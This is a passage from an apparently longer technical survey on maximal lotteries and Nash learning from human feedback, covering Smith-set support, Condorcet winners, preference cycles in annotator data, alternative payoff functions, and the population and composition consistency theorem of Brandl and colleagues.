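A maximal lottery never uses a response outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery p did, and let p′ be p with its outside responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. When p returns a response from the Smith set, p′ ties with it on average. When p returns one from outside, p′ wins, because every member of the Smith set beats every response outside it. So p′ beats p, and p can't be maximal. (If p lies entirely outside the Smith set, any member of the set beats it.)

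*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves this for NLHF and shows that the support can be strictly smaller than the Smith set. Its example has the same pattern of majorities as the four colours, with every majority at two thirds. The four responses form a cycle, so all of them are in the Smith set, but the only equilibrium mixes three of them evenly.

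If no two responses are tied, a mixed equilibrium policy must use at least three responses. If it used only a and b, its margin against each would have to be zero, which requires M(a, b) = 0. So when annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, the equilibrium can't be a mixture of only those two.

Whenever the maximal lottery is unique, its support contains an odd number of responses, whatever the margins are. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, derives this from the fact that a matrix with M(y, y′) = −M(y′, y) and an odd number of rows has determinant zero. Suppose a unique maximal lottery used four responses. If we set one aside, the margins among the other three form a matrix with determinant zero, so we can adjust the probabilities of those three slightly while keeping the lottery's margins against them at zero and without making its margin against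 the fourth negative. Rescaling then gives a second maximal lottery, which contradicts uniqueness. Without uniqueness, the number can be even. In the original example with yellow, lotteries in the middle of the segment use all four colours, even though no pair is tied.

Brandl finds the whole distribution of supports for random games in which each margin is drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, such as a normal distribution. With n responses, every set of odd size has probability 1/2^(n−1) of being the support, and sets of even size have probability zero. With three responses, each single response has probability 1/4, as does the set of all three. Brandl proves this by reversing all the margins between a set of responses and the rest. Varying the set produces 2^(n−1) different, equally likely matrices, and each odd-sized set is the support for exactly one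 of them.

So the support contains half of all the responses on average. The same formula holds if a fair coin decides the winner of each pair and only wins count. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) contrasts this with the Smith set, which typically contains every alternative in such random tournaments. Liu and colleagues infer from the size of the Smith set that NLHF could preserve preferences for every response. Under Brandl's formula, this is possible but very unlikely. With 21 responses, the chance that the equilibrium uses all of them is about one in a million.

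Real populations don't produce independent margins. If two thirds of annotators prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, then at least a third must prefer a to c, provided each has a consistent ranking. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations in which the average support had fewer than four members, with up to 30 alternatives and under several assumptions about how preferences arise. With independent margins, the average support for 30 alternatives would have 15 members. Part of the difference comes from profiles in which a single response beats all the others.

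### Approximations with few responses

Even when the exact lottery uses many responses, a short list can do almost as well. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, prove that for any small ε there is a list of about π/(8ε²) candidates, possibly with repeats, such that on average at most a share 1/2 + ε of voters prefer any given rival to a random pick from the list. The length of the list does not depend on the number of voters or candidates. About 40 entries limit every rival to 60 per cent, and about 160 limit them to 55 per cent. With only four entries, the limit is 78 per cent.

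The construction draws k responses at random from a maximal lottery and then returns each with probability 1/k. The usual proof for such samples bounds the error against each rival separately, so the sample has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Charikar and colleagues avoid this by using each voter's ranking of the responses. For each rival, the share of the sample that the voter ranks below it estimates the probability that the maximal lottery returns something the voter ranks lower. A classical statistical inequality bounds the largest error over all positions in the ranking at once, however many responses it contains. Averaging over voters gives an expected error of at most about √(π/(8k)), so at least one sample has an error no larger than that.

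Zero-sum games in general have no such guarantee, and the logarithm is then unavoidable. This matters for NLHF because a learned preference model need not match any population of people with consistent rankings. For the 10⁹⁴ possible responses of the earlier example, the usual proof gives a list of about 43,000 responses, still a tiny fraction of the total, against which no rival wins more than 55 per cent of the time. Both results concern only win rates, and a short list can leave out most of the responses in the exact lottery's support.

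### Vast and infinite response spaces

It is difficult to observe the exact support of a language model's equilibrium. A standard language model gives every possible next piece of text some positive probability, however small, so its policy can approach a lottery with a small support but never equal it. Nor does a sample of a few hundred answers reveal how many responses the exact lottery uses. Such a sample can still stand in for the lottery in the game. If a developer drew 160 answers from an exact maximal lottery and afterwards picked from that list at random, the strongest rival would be preferred about 55 per cent of the time at most, on average over possible lists. (This again assumes annotators with consistent rankings.)

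If responses can be arbitrarily long, a maximal lottery may not exist. Suppose annotators always prefer the longer of two responses. For any lottery, there is some length that its responses fall below 99 per cent of the time, so a response of that length beats it almost every time. A maximum length removes the problem. A maximal lottery also exists if every response in some finite set beats every response outside it by majority. A maximal lottery on that set is maximal overall, because it ties or beats every response inside the set and beats every response outside.

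For continuous responses, such as images described by a fixed number of brightness values between 0 and 1, an equilibrium still exists if the margins change continuously with the responses. *Sion's Minimax Theorem and Nash Equilibria of Symmetric Multi-Players Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that the existence of a symmetric equilibrium in games with continuous strategies is equivalent to a version of Maurice Sion's generalization of the minimax theorem. The bound of Charikar and colleagues also holds whenever a maximal lottery exists and voters have consistent rankings, since their proof does not depend on the number of candidates. The parity argument does not extend to an infinite support, because it adds up a whole number for each response.

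## Condorcet winners and when the policy becomes deterministic

Without the KL penalty, an NLHF policy can give the same response to a prompt every time, as a reward-maximizing policy does. This happens whenever the prompt has a Condorcet winner. If no two responses tie, this is the only case in which it happens.

### One response or at least three

Suppose c is a Condorcet winner, so M(c, y) > 0 for every other response y. The expected margin of a lottery p against c is

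Σ p(y) M(y, c) = −Σ p(y) M(c, y), summed over all responses y other than c

If c is a Condorcet winner, the expected margin of a lottery p against c is negative whenever p gives any other response a positive probability. A maximal lottery has no negative expected margin against any response, so it must return c with probability one. Voting theorists call a rule with this property Condorcet consistent.

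Conversely, if always returning y is maximal, then y's margin against every other response is at least zero. If there are no ties, these margins are all positive and y is a Condorcet winner. So with no ties and no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium must mix, and by the earlier argument it mixes at least three responses. Ties allow exceptions. For example, if a beats b, b beats c by the same margin, and a ties with c, there is no Condorcet winner, but always returning a is maximal, and so is an even mixture of a and c.

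The size of the winner's majorities makes no difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one response beats three others with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, while those three form a cycle among themselves. The equilibrium policy returns the first response every time, so neither a cycle nor a close vote is enough to make the policy randomize.

The change from mixing to a single response can be abrupt. Suppose 1,001 annotators rank three responses, and a beats b by 333 votes, b beats c by 333, and c beats a by one. The rule for three-way cycles gives a and c just under half the probability each, and b about 0.15 per cent. If one annotator who ranks c directly above a swaps them, a becomes the Condorcet winner and the policy always returns it. The smooth behaviour that Munos and colleagues described for their three groups depends on each pairwise majority continuing to favour the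 same response.

A reward model can score another option above the Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which two of five people rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and the other three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins only six, because two people prefer green to blue and nobody prefers green to red. A reward model fitted to all these comparisons gives red the highest score, and a policy that maximizes the reward never returns blue.

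If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, as shown in the previous section. Liu and colleagues add that, without ties, the responses divide into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single response or a set whose members form a cycle, and every response beats everything in the tiers below its own. The top tier is the Smith set. It can't have two members, since one would beat the other. If it has three, the equilibrium is unique and gives each of them positive probability.

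### Which majorities a reward function can represent

A reward function represents the majority preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. This requirement is weaker than the Bradley–Terry formula because the score differences need not match the sizes of the majorities. Even so, Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, such a function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

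The colour example showed why a cycle rules the function out. If there is no cycle, we can find a Condorcet winner by starting with any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. This path never returns to an earlier response, so it must end at one that nothing beats. We then give the winner the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the remaining responses.

Checking every group of three is enough to find out whether there are any cycles. Any longer cycle has three consecutive members a, b and c, where a beats b and b beats c. If c beats a, these three already form a cycle. Otherwise a beats c, and leaving out b gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

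Even when a suitable reward function exists, training may not find it. In the example with five people, majorities rank blue above red and red above green, with no cycle, but the fitted scores put red first. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the population exactly, reward-based training and Nash-equilibrium training both return the Condorcet winner once fully optimized.

### Random rankings over many responses

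Liu and colleagues estimate how common cycles and winners are by assuming that annotators draw their rankings independently from the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, picks the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture.

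With at least three annotators and weights between fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on n. With m annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up to a whole number. For three annotators this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. For any even number of annotators it is 1/n, and for large odd numbers it is close to that.

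A rough calculation explains the rate for three annotators. A response is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it for two or more of them. Suppose each annotator ranks about k of the n responses above it. Under impartial culture the rankings are independent, so any two annotators have about k²/n of these higher-ranked responses in common, and the response is unlikely to win if k is much larger than √n. One annotator ranks a given response that high with probability about 1/√n, and all three do so with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that one exists is about n^(−1/2).

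Sauermann found this rate for impartial culture in 2022, and Liu and colleagues extend it to unequal weights. They also show that the probability still goes to zero if some annotators, such as four out of eleven, have arbitrary rankings. They conclude that NLHF will usually produce a mixed policy and so preserve minority preferences, although mixing doesn't guarantee that any particular minority gets what it wants.

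These results keep the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight λ′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. If the number of annotators grows instead and the weights differ, the panel will almost certainly have no cycles once it is large enough, and its Condorcet winner will be the response with the largest weight. A reward model can represent the population's pairwise preferences exactly, so the cycles in the theorem come from sampling a small panel.

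For instance, suppose one response has weight 10 and each of its 1,000 rivals has weight 1. With three annotators, each rival has a 2.3 per cent chance of beating it, so on average about 23 rivals do. With 101 annotators, the chance that at least one rival beats it is less than one in a billion billion.

Closer contests need far more annotators. If 1,000 responses have weights evenly spaced from 1 to 2, the expected margin between the top two is 0.00025, and a panel would need about 16 million annotators for that margin to exceed one standard error. Panels of realistic size would often produce cycles near the top, but mostly among responses that the population finds almost equally good.

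The bounds on the weights also matter. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, each annotator prefers the worst response to the best with probability 1/11. Annotators would prefer most possible strings of text to the best response far less often than that, so n should be the number of plausible answers to a prompt, which may be far smaller than the number of possible strings.

### Structured disagreement

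Annotators in the Luce model all draw from the same weights, so the model leaves out camps with opposed tastes and any common scale on which people differ. Such structure can guarantee a Condorcet winner. For example, if each annotator ranks responses by how close they are to an ideal length, the rankings are single-peaked, and an odd number of annotators always has a Condorcet winner, however many responses there are.

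*Map of Elections* (2024) names two other structures with the same guarantee. In a single-crossing profile, the annotators can be ordered so that, for any two responses, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. This could happen if annotators differed only in how much caution they wanted. In a group-separable profile, any set of responses can be split into two parts such that each annotator prefers everything in one part to everything in the other. With an even number of annotators, all three structures still guarantee a response that no other response beats.

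The way preferences are structured can also produce cycles that persist in large populations. Three groups of equal size that rank colours like Ana, Bob and Carla form a cycle however many people are in each. If annotators care about several qualities and prefer responses near their own ideal combination, there is usually no Condorcet winner unless their ideals have a special symmetry.

Condorcet winners are much more common when each voter ranks the candidates consistently than when the margins are independent, even if the rankings have no further structure. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated 100,000 profiles for each of several combinations of candidates and voters, treating every way of distributing the voters over the possible rankings as equally likely. With 501 voters, the maximal lottery was deterministic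 in 75 per cent of profiles with five candidates, 48 per cent with eleven and 31 per cent with 21. With independent margins, as in the random games of the previous section, the figure for 21 candidates would be one in 50,000. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker expect less mixing in real elections than in their simulations, because models of this kind are known to underestimate how often Condorcet winners exist.

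### Counts from elections, polls and annotators

Political elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined three collections of ranked ballots, and also a large set of online polls:

| Data | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 |
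| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections had no Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar rate, 13 out of 1,171, though the two collections may overlap. Brandt, in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, cites a 1992 analysis of 36 elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner. He also cites a 2011 summary of 37 studies, which concluded that the Condorcet paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

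One of the two US exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won under the actual rules. A maximal lottery would have elected him with probability 0.62, Manigo with 0.33 and Resnick with 0.05. The other exception was a 2021 council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, in which three of the five candidates formed a cycle with majorities of 225, 73 and 15 votes.

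About 26 per cent of the internet polls had no Condorcet winner. Polls with one averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, whereas the elections averaged between five and seven candidates and thousands of voters. Small panels produce more cycles and more ties, and Todd and Volić's count does not separate the two.

Condorcet winners are also less common when the "voters" are criteria instead of people. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built elections with 15 candidates and 30 votes from sources such as races, music charts and statistical indicators. Overall, 86 per cent of the elections had a Condorcet winner, compared with 37 per cent of those that ranked cities by quality-of-life indicators. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that cycles are widespread when measures of accuracy and efficiency are used as voters to compare language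 models, though it counts a school subject as cyclic if any three of its six measures produce a cycle. An annotator who weighs accuracy against brevity combines such criteria into a single ranking before voting, so these figures don't show how often annotators' majority preferences cycle.

For language-model responses judged by people, there seems to be no published count of either majority cycles or Condorcet winners. Related work measures or constructs something else:

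- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers. GPT-4o's own preferences formed cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent. These are inconsistencies within one judge, and a majority can cycle even when every judge is consistent.
- *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trains preference models on cycles that it constructs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It chooses three responses so that each beats the next on a different quality.
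- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes cycles in preference labels as typical of near-ties, subjective tasks and disagreements between groups of annotators. Its procedure corrects such labels or gives them less weight, and it doesn't report how many there were.

A direct measurement would need many people to judge the same set of responses. With 21 responses and 101 annotators, a single prompt would require 21,210 pairwise judgments or 101 complete rankings. Until someone collects such data, the election results are the best evidence about human majorities, but they come from contests with a handful of distinct candidates. A language model chooses among a vast number of texts, many of which differ by only a few words. Cycles could be much more common among such texts, or common only among those that people can hardly tell apart.

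### Payoffs other than the win rate

Shi and colleagues examine which of these properties depend on using the win rate as the payoff. They replace P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ maps numbers between 0 and 1 to real numbers. NLHF uses Ψ(t) = t. If Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′). The best response is then the same whatever the opponent does, and the game reduces to maximizing reward.

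For other choices of Ψ, the game may treat the two players differently, so the properties below refer to the first player's equilibrium policy. Assuming no ties, Shi and colleagues prove that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
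| Also mixes whenever there is no winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Never leaves the Smith set (Smith consistency) | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

The second and third rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

The first condition depends only on whether a response gets more or less than half the votes. A player who always returns the Condorcet winner c gets a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), because c gets more than half the votes against every rival. Any other policy sometimes returns a response that loses to c, so its average payoff against an opponent who always returns c is below Ψ(1/2). The sizes of the majorities don't matter to this argument, so it holds even if Ψ rewards a narrow win more than a landslide.

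If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy depends on how Ψ weighs losses against wins. Suppose Ψ counts losses three times as heavily, so Ψ(t) is t − 1/2 when t is above 1/2 and 3(t − 1/2) when it is below. Let a, b and c form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and let d lose to each of them by 51 to 49. Always returning d guarantees a payoff of at least −0.03, while the even mixture of a, b and c gets (0 + 1/6 − 1/2)/3 = −1/9 against any one of them. The equilibrium policy therefore always returns d, even though d loses to every other response. The condition for mixing excludes payoffs that penalize losses in this way.

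Counting wins three times as heavily as losses satisfies that condition but can still break Smith consistency. One example has two cycles of three responses, again with two-thirds majorities, where every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51 to 49. If both players mix evenly within the same cycle, the first player now gets 1/9. If they use different cycles, the first player gets 0.03 for using the upper cycle or −0.01 for using the lower one. The first player wants to match the opponent's cycle and the opponent wants to avoid a match, so both randomize between the cycles. In equilibrium, the first player uses the lower cycle about 40 per cent of the time, although the Smith set contains only the upper one.

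Unless Ψ jumps at 1/2, Smith consistency requires wins and losses of the same size to balance exactly, so Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2) must be an odd function of the margin, as in Fishburn's broader definition of maximal lotteries. The log-odds payoff qualifies as long as no vote is unanimous, since it is infinite at 0 and 1. For the twelve annotators of the earlier example, it gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.16, 0.33 and 0.52, close to the 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the ordinary maximal lottery. (Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff can, in general, make the probabilities match a chosen target.) If Ψ does jump at 1/2, wins and losses need not balance. For example, a payoff that gives 1 for any win and −3 for any loss is still Smith consistent, because a narrow loss counts as much as a heavy one.

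The same conditions apply to errors in a learned preference model, if we treat its output as a distorted version of the true P. The policy still finds a Condorcet winner if the model gives exactly one half when it compares a response with itself and puts every other comparison on the correct side of one half. Smith consistency also requires the model's outputs for the two orders of a pair to sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including Munos and colleagues' model, don't guarantee this. A model that exaggerates losses relative to wins can cause the first failure above, and one that exaggerates wins can cause the second.

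A developer can restore the balance by running the model on both orders and using

½ [P(y ≻ y′) + 1 − P(y′ ≻ y)]

as the payoff. This doubles the number of evaluations. If the model's outputs for both orders favour the correct response, so does the average.

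## Population and composition consistency

Many payoffs besides the win rate keep the equilibrium policy inside the Smith set, but two further axioms single out the win rate. Population consistency concerns merging two groups of annotators, and composition consistency concerns candidate responses that are variants of one another. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both. Part of their motivation is to prevent a planner from manipulating the outcome by splitting the electorate into convenient groups or adding variants of an option.

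### Merging two groups

Brandl and colleagues describe a profile R by the share of voters who hold each ranking. They call such a profile fractional. A rule f assigns to every profile a non-empty set f(R) of lotteries, which usually has only one member. If one group has profile R₁, another has R₂, and the first makes up a share λ of the combined population, the merged profile is λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂. Population consistency requires, for every λ between 0 and 1,

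f(R₁) ∩ f(R₂) ⊆ f(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂)

In words, if both groups choose a lottery separately, the merged population must choose it too.

Maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom because margins average in the same way as profiles. If pᵀM₁ ≥ 0 and pᵀM₂ ≥ 0, then

pᵀ(λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂) = λpᵀM₁ + (1 − λ)pᵀM₂ ≥ 0

The same argument applies to approximate equilibria. If no opponent beats p more than 55 per cent of the time in either group, none does in the merged population.

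Borda's rule is also population consistent. A response's Borda score in the merged population is the weighted average of its scores in the two groups, so a response that ranks first in both groups ranks first overall. Random dictatorship is population consistent for a similar reason, since its probabilities are shares of first choices. A developer who moves from a reward model to NLHF therefore doesn't gain population consistency, at least if the reward model ranks responses by Borda score.

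Deterministic rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can't satisfy population consistency. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove this with nine voters in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. In a first group of six, two people rank a ≻ b ≻ c, two rank b ≻ c ≻ a and two rank c ≻ a ≻ b. The majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the rule returns a. In a second group of three, two people rank a ≻ c ≻ b and one ranks c ≻ a ≻ b, so a is the Condorcet winner and the rule returns a again. Population consistency then requires a when the groups merge, but c now beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so the rule must return c. If it returns b or c for the first group, relabelling the candidates gives the same contradiction. With three candidates, nine is the smallest number of voters for which every such rule violates the axiom.

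The maximal lottery avoids the contradiction because it returns the even mixture for the first group and always returns a for the second. The groups have no lottery in common, so population consistency doesn't constrain the result for the merged population. Response a has probability 1/3 in the first group and 1 in the second, but 0 in the merged population. Under random dictatorship, a's probability in the merged population would lie between its probabilities in the two groups.

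Maximal lotteries violate a stronger axiom, reinforcement, which requires equality instead of inclusion whenever the two groups have a maximal lottery in common. Brandl merges three voters whose rankings form a cycle, like those of Ana, Bob and Carla, with three who hold the reversed rankings. Each group has the even mixture as its only maximal lottery, but after the merger every margin is zero and all lotteries are maximal. Reinforcement can fail only when the merged population has several maximal lotteries, which is rare.

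### Blocks of similar responses

A set B of responses is a component, or block, if its members are next to each other in every annotator's ranking. Each annotator then places any response outside B either above the whole block or below the whole block. Let A′ contain all the responses outside B and one representative b of the block. Composition consistency requires that

f(R) = f(R|A′) ×_b f(R|B)

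where R|A′ and R|B are the profile restricted to those responses. The product takes a lottery p from the first set and a lottery q from the second. It gives each response x outside the block probability p(x), and each response x inside it probability p(b)q(x). So the rule can first decide how much probability the block gets and then divide that probability as if the block were the only choice.

Cloning consistency is weaker because it requires only that the probabilities outside the block be the same for A′ as for the full set. The rule may divide the remaining probability within the block in any way. A language model can create blocks by generating near-duplicates of one answer.

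Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example that, apart from the names, is the earlier cycle among twelve annotators with c split into two variants:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a ≻ b ≻ c₂ ≻ c₁ |
| 3 | b ≻ c₂ ≻ c₁ ≻ a |
| 3 | c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ a ≻ b |
| 2 | c₂ ≻ c₁ ≻ a ≻ b |

Before the split, the maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/2 to c. Within the block, nine of the twelve prefer c₂ to c₁, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on c₂. By composition consistency, the lottery over all four responses should assign 1/6 to a, 1/3 to b, 1/2 to c₂ and zero to c₁.

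The lottery's margins against a, b and c₂ are still zero, because c₂ has the same margins against a and b as c had. Against c₁, a and b together contribute zero, as they did against c. The lottery returns c₂ half the time, and c₂ beats c₁ by 1/2, so the total margin against c₁ is 1/4. No margin is negative, so the lottery is maximal.

The general proof has the same two cases. Let p be maximal on A′ and q maximal on the block. Against a response outside the block, all the block's members have the same margin, so it makes no difference how the lottery divides probability among them, and the combined lottery does as well as p. Against a response x inside the block, the combined margin is

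(p's margin against b) + p(b) × (q's margin against x)

and neither term is negative.

Conversely, every maximal lottery r on the full set splits in this way. Suppose r gives the block a positive probability s. An opponent could copy r outside the block and, with probability s, draw from some other lottery on the block. Everything then cancels except the contests inside the block, which have weight s². Since r can't lose to this opponent, its distribution inside the block must be maximal there. An opponent who instead uses r's own distribution inside the block ties with r there, so r's division of probability between the block and the other responses must be maximal too. If r gives the block zero probability, any maximal lottery on the block can serve as the distribution inside it.

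Other rules give different results for the same twelve annotators. On this example, Berker and colleagues test instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes.

| Rule | With a, b, c | With a, b, c₁, c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 0, 1/2 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3, 1/4, 5/12 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/4, 1/6 |
| Borda | a and c tie | c₂ wins |
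| Instant-runoff | c wins | c₁ wins |

Random dictatorship leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged, as cloning consistency requires. However, it isn't composition consistent, because it returns c₁ more often than c₂ even though three quarters of the annotators prefer c₂. Instant-runoff voting also fails composition consistency, and more severely. Under Borda's rule, a ties for first place but loses once a variant of c is added, so the rule isn't even cloning consistent.

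### The characterization theorem

The theorem of Brandl and colleagues concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- **Continuity.** Suppose a sequence of profiles approaches R, f chooses a lottery at each of them, and these lotteries approach p. Then f also chooses p at R.
- **Convexity.** If f chooses two lotteries, it also chooses every mixture of them.
- **Decisiveness.** Arbitrarily close to every profile there is one at which f chooses a single lottery.
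- **Unanimity.** If there are only two responses and everyone prefers the same one, f always returns it.

The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible alternatives, though each choice is from a finite set. Under these conditions, f is population consistent and composition consistent if and only if f(R) is the set of maximal lotteries for every profile R.

The conditions allow f to use the full rankings, but the theorem implies that a rule satisfying both axioms can use only the margins. For instance, it can't distinguish the two populations in the earlier example that had identical preference matrices, although b was everyone's middle choice in only one of them. Anyone who thinks this difference should affect the outcome has to reject one of the axioms or conditions.

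The proof first shows that the majority's response must win when there are only two. Consider a rule that returns each of two responses in proportion to its votes, and suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40 per cent rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Both {b, c} and {a, b} are blocks. Treating {b, c} as the block gives response a probability 0.6, while treating {a, b} as the block gives it 60 per cent of 0.6, or 0.36. Composition consistency requires these probabilities to be equal, so it excludes the proportional rule. More generally, if a rule gives the larger side of a 60–40 split probability x, then x² must equal x, so x is zero or one. The full proof also covers rules that choose several lotteries. Repeated squaring and continuity show that a rule that chooses any genuine mixture of two responses must choose all of their mixtures, which decisiveness allows only at isolated profiles. Unanimity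 and population consistency then ensure that the majority's response wins.

Composition consistency implies much of majority rule, although majorities don't appear in its definition. Anyone who wants a 60–40 split in preferences to produce a 60–40 lottery has to reject composition consistency.

The second step rules out lotteries that are not maximal. Suppose f chooses a lottery p that loses to some response x. Brandl and colleagues replace the responses in p with different numbers of variants, so that p becomes an even mixture. They then average over all ways of relabelling the variants, so that x beats each variant by the same margin. Population consistency ensures that f still chooses the even mixture. Merging in further profiles turns x into a Condorcet winner and brings the profile close to one where all rankings are equally common. Near that profile, the axioms force f to choose any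 Condorcet winner, so f chooses both x and the mixture. More mergers produce a whole region of profiles where f chooses both, which contradicts decisiveness.

It remains to show that f chooses every maximal lottery at R. For each corner of the set of maximal lotteries, there are profiles arbitrarily close to R that each have a single maximal lottery, and these lotteries approach the corner as the profiles approach R. By the second step, f must choose these lotteries, so by continuity it also chooses the corner at R. Since the set of lotteries f chooses is convex, it also contains all mixtures of the corners, and therefore every maximal lottery.

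Fishburn's variant with cubed margins shows what population consistency contributes. It satisfies composition consistency, since the proof above works for any odd function of the margins, but with four or more responses it can fail when groups merge. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same cycle among a, b and c, with equal margins. In the first group, a beats a fourth response d by 0.06, while d beats b and c by 0.04 each. The second group is the same with a and b exchanged in their contests with d. In units of a millionth, the cubed margins of a, b and c against d add up to 216 − 64 − 64 = 88 in each group, so both groups choose the even mixture of a, b and c. In the merged population, a and b beat d by only 0.01 each and c still loses by 0.04. The sum is 1 + 1 − 64 = −62, so d beats the mixture that both groups chose. (With plain margins, neither group chooses this mixture, because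 6 − 4 − 4 is negative.)

Brandl and colleagues also give a second version of the theorem that weakens composition consistency to cloning consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies both population consistency and cloning consistency. Adding Condorcet consistency excludes it and again leaves only maximal lotteries. This version requires less of how a rule treats blocks, but it explicitly assumes that a Condorcet winner should win, which a defender of proportional lotteries would dispute.

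### Why deterministic rules fail

No deterministic rule that meets the four conditions is both population consistent and cloning consistent. A deterministic rule here selects one or more winning responses and allows any lottery over them. The proof uses six profiles of three responses in which a and b must both win. One is the three-way cycle, where symmetry forces all three responses to tie. Mixtures of the six profiles fill a full-dimensional region of the space of all profiles, and population consistency makes a and b tie throughout it, which violates decisiveness. If decisiveness is dropped, the rule that returns every response not unanimously ranked below another satisfies both consistency axioms, but it seldom narrows the choice much.

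Borda's rule satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. The bipartisan set, which names as winners all responses with positive probability in the maximal lottery, satisfies composition consistency but not population consistency. In a three-way cycle, it declares each response a winner in its own right, whereas the maximal lottery accepts only one particular mixture. The distinctive advantage of maximal lotteries over a reward model is that they satisfy both axioms. Brandl and colleagues present this as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

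### From shares to individual voters

Fractional profiles contain no individuals, so they can't express what happens when one more person votes. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove the theorem for profiles that count a finite number of voters. They replace the old conditions as follows and keep convexity:

| Fractional profiles | Finite numbers of voters |
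|---|---|
| Only shares matter, by construction | Homogeneity: copying the whole electorate changes nothing |
| Unanimity | Faithfulness: with one voter and two alternatives, the worse one is not the only choice |
| Continuity | If adding a fixed group to any number of copies of an electorate always gives only p, the electorate alone also chooses p |
| Decisiveness | Resolvability: if there are several lotteries, adding some single voter leaves only one |

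Maximal lotteries satisfy a stronger condition than resolvability. An electorate with several maximal lotteries must have an even number of voters, since the theorem on odd numbers of voters guarantees a unique maximal lottery when the number is odd. Adding any one voter therefore makes the maximal lottery unique.

The new proof needs a weaker form of continuity and allows any real probabilities, whereas the original allowed only rational ones. The version with cloning and Condorcet consistency carries over for rules whose sets of lotteries have corners with rational probabilities. Brandl and Brandt show that convexity is necessary in their setting, since a rule that returns only the maximal lotteries with rational probabilities meets all the other requirements. They leave open whether homogeneity is necessary too.

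The uniqueness result also requires an infinite supply of alternatives. With any finite supply of five or more, some rule satisfies both axioms but returns some non-maximal lotteries for some profiles. Brandl and Brandt add that the lotteries such a rule returns must still be approximately maximal. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many texts, so the uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply to it. Maximal lotteries still satisfy both axioms however many texts there are.

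### Pooling annotators from two countries

Suppose a developer collects rankings of the same responses from n₁ annotators in one country and n₂ in another. The pooled margins are

M = (n₁M₁ + n₂M₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

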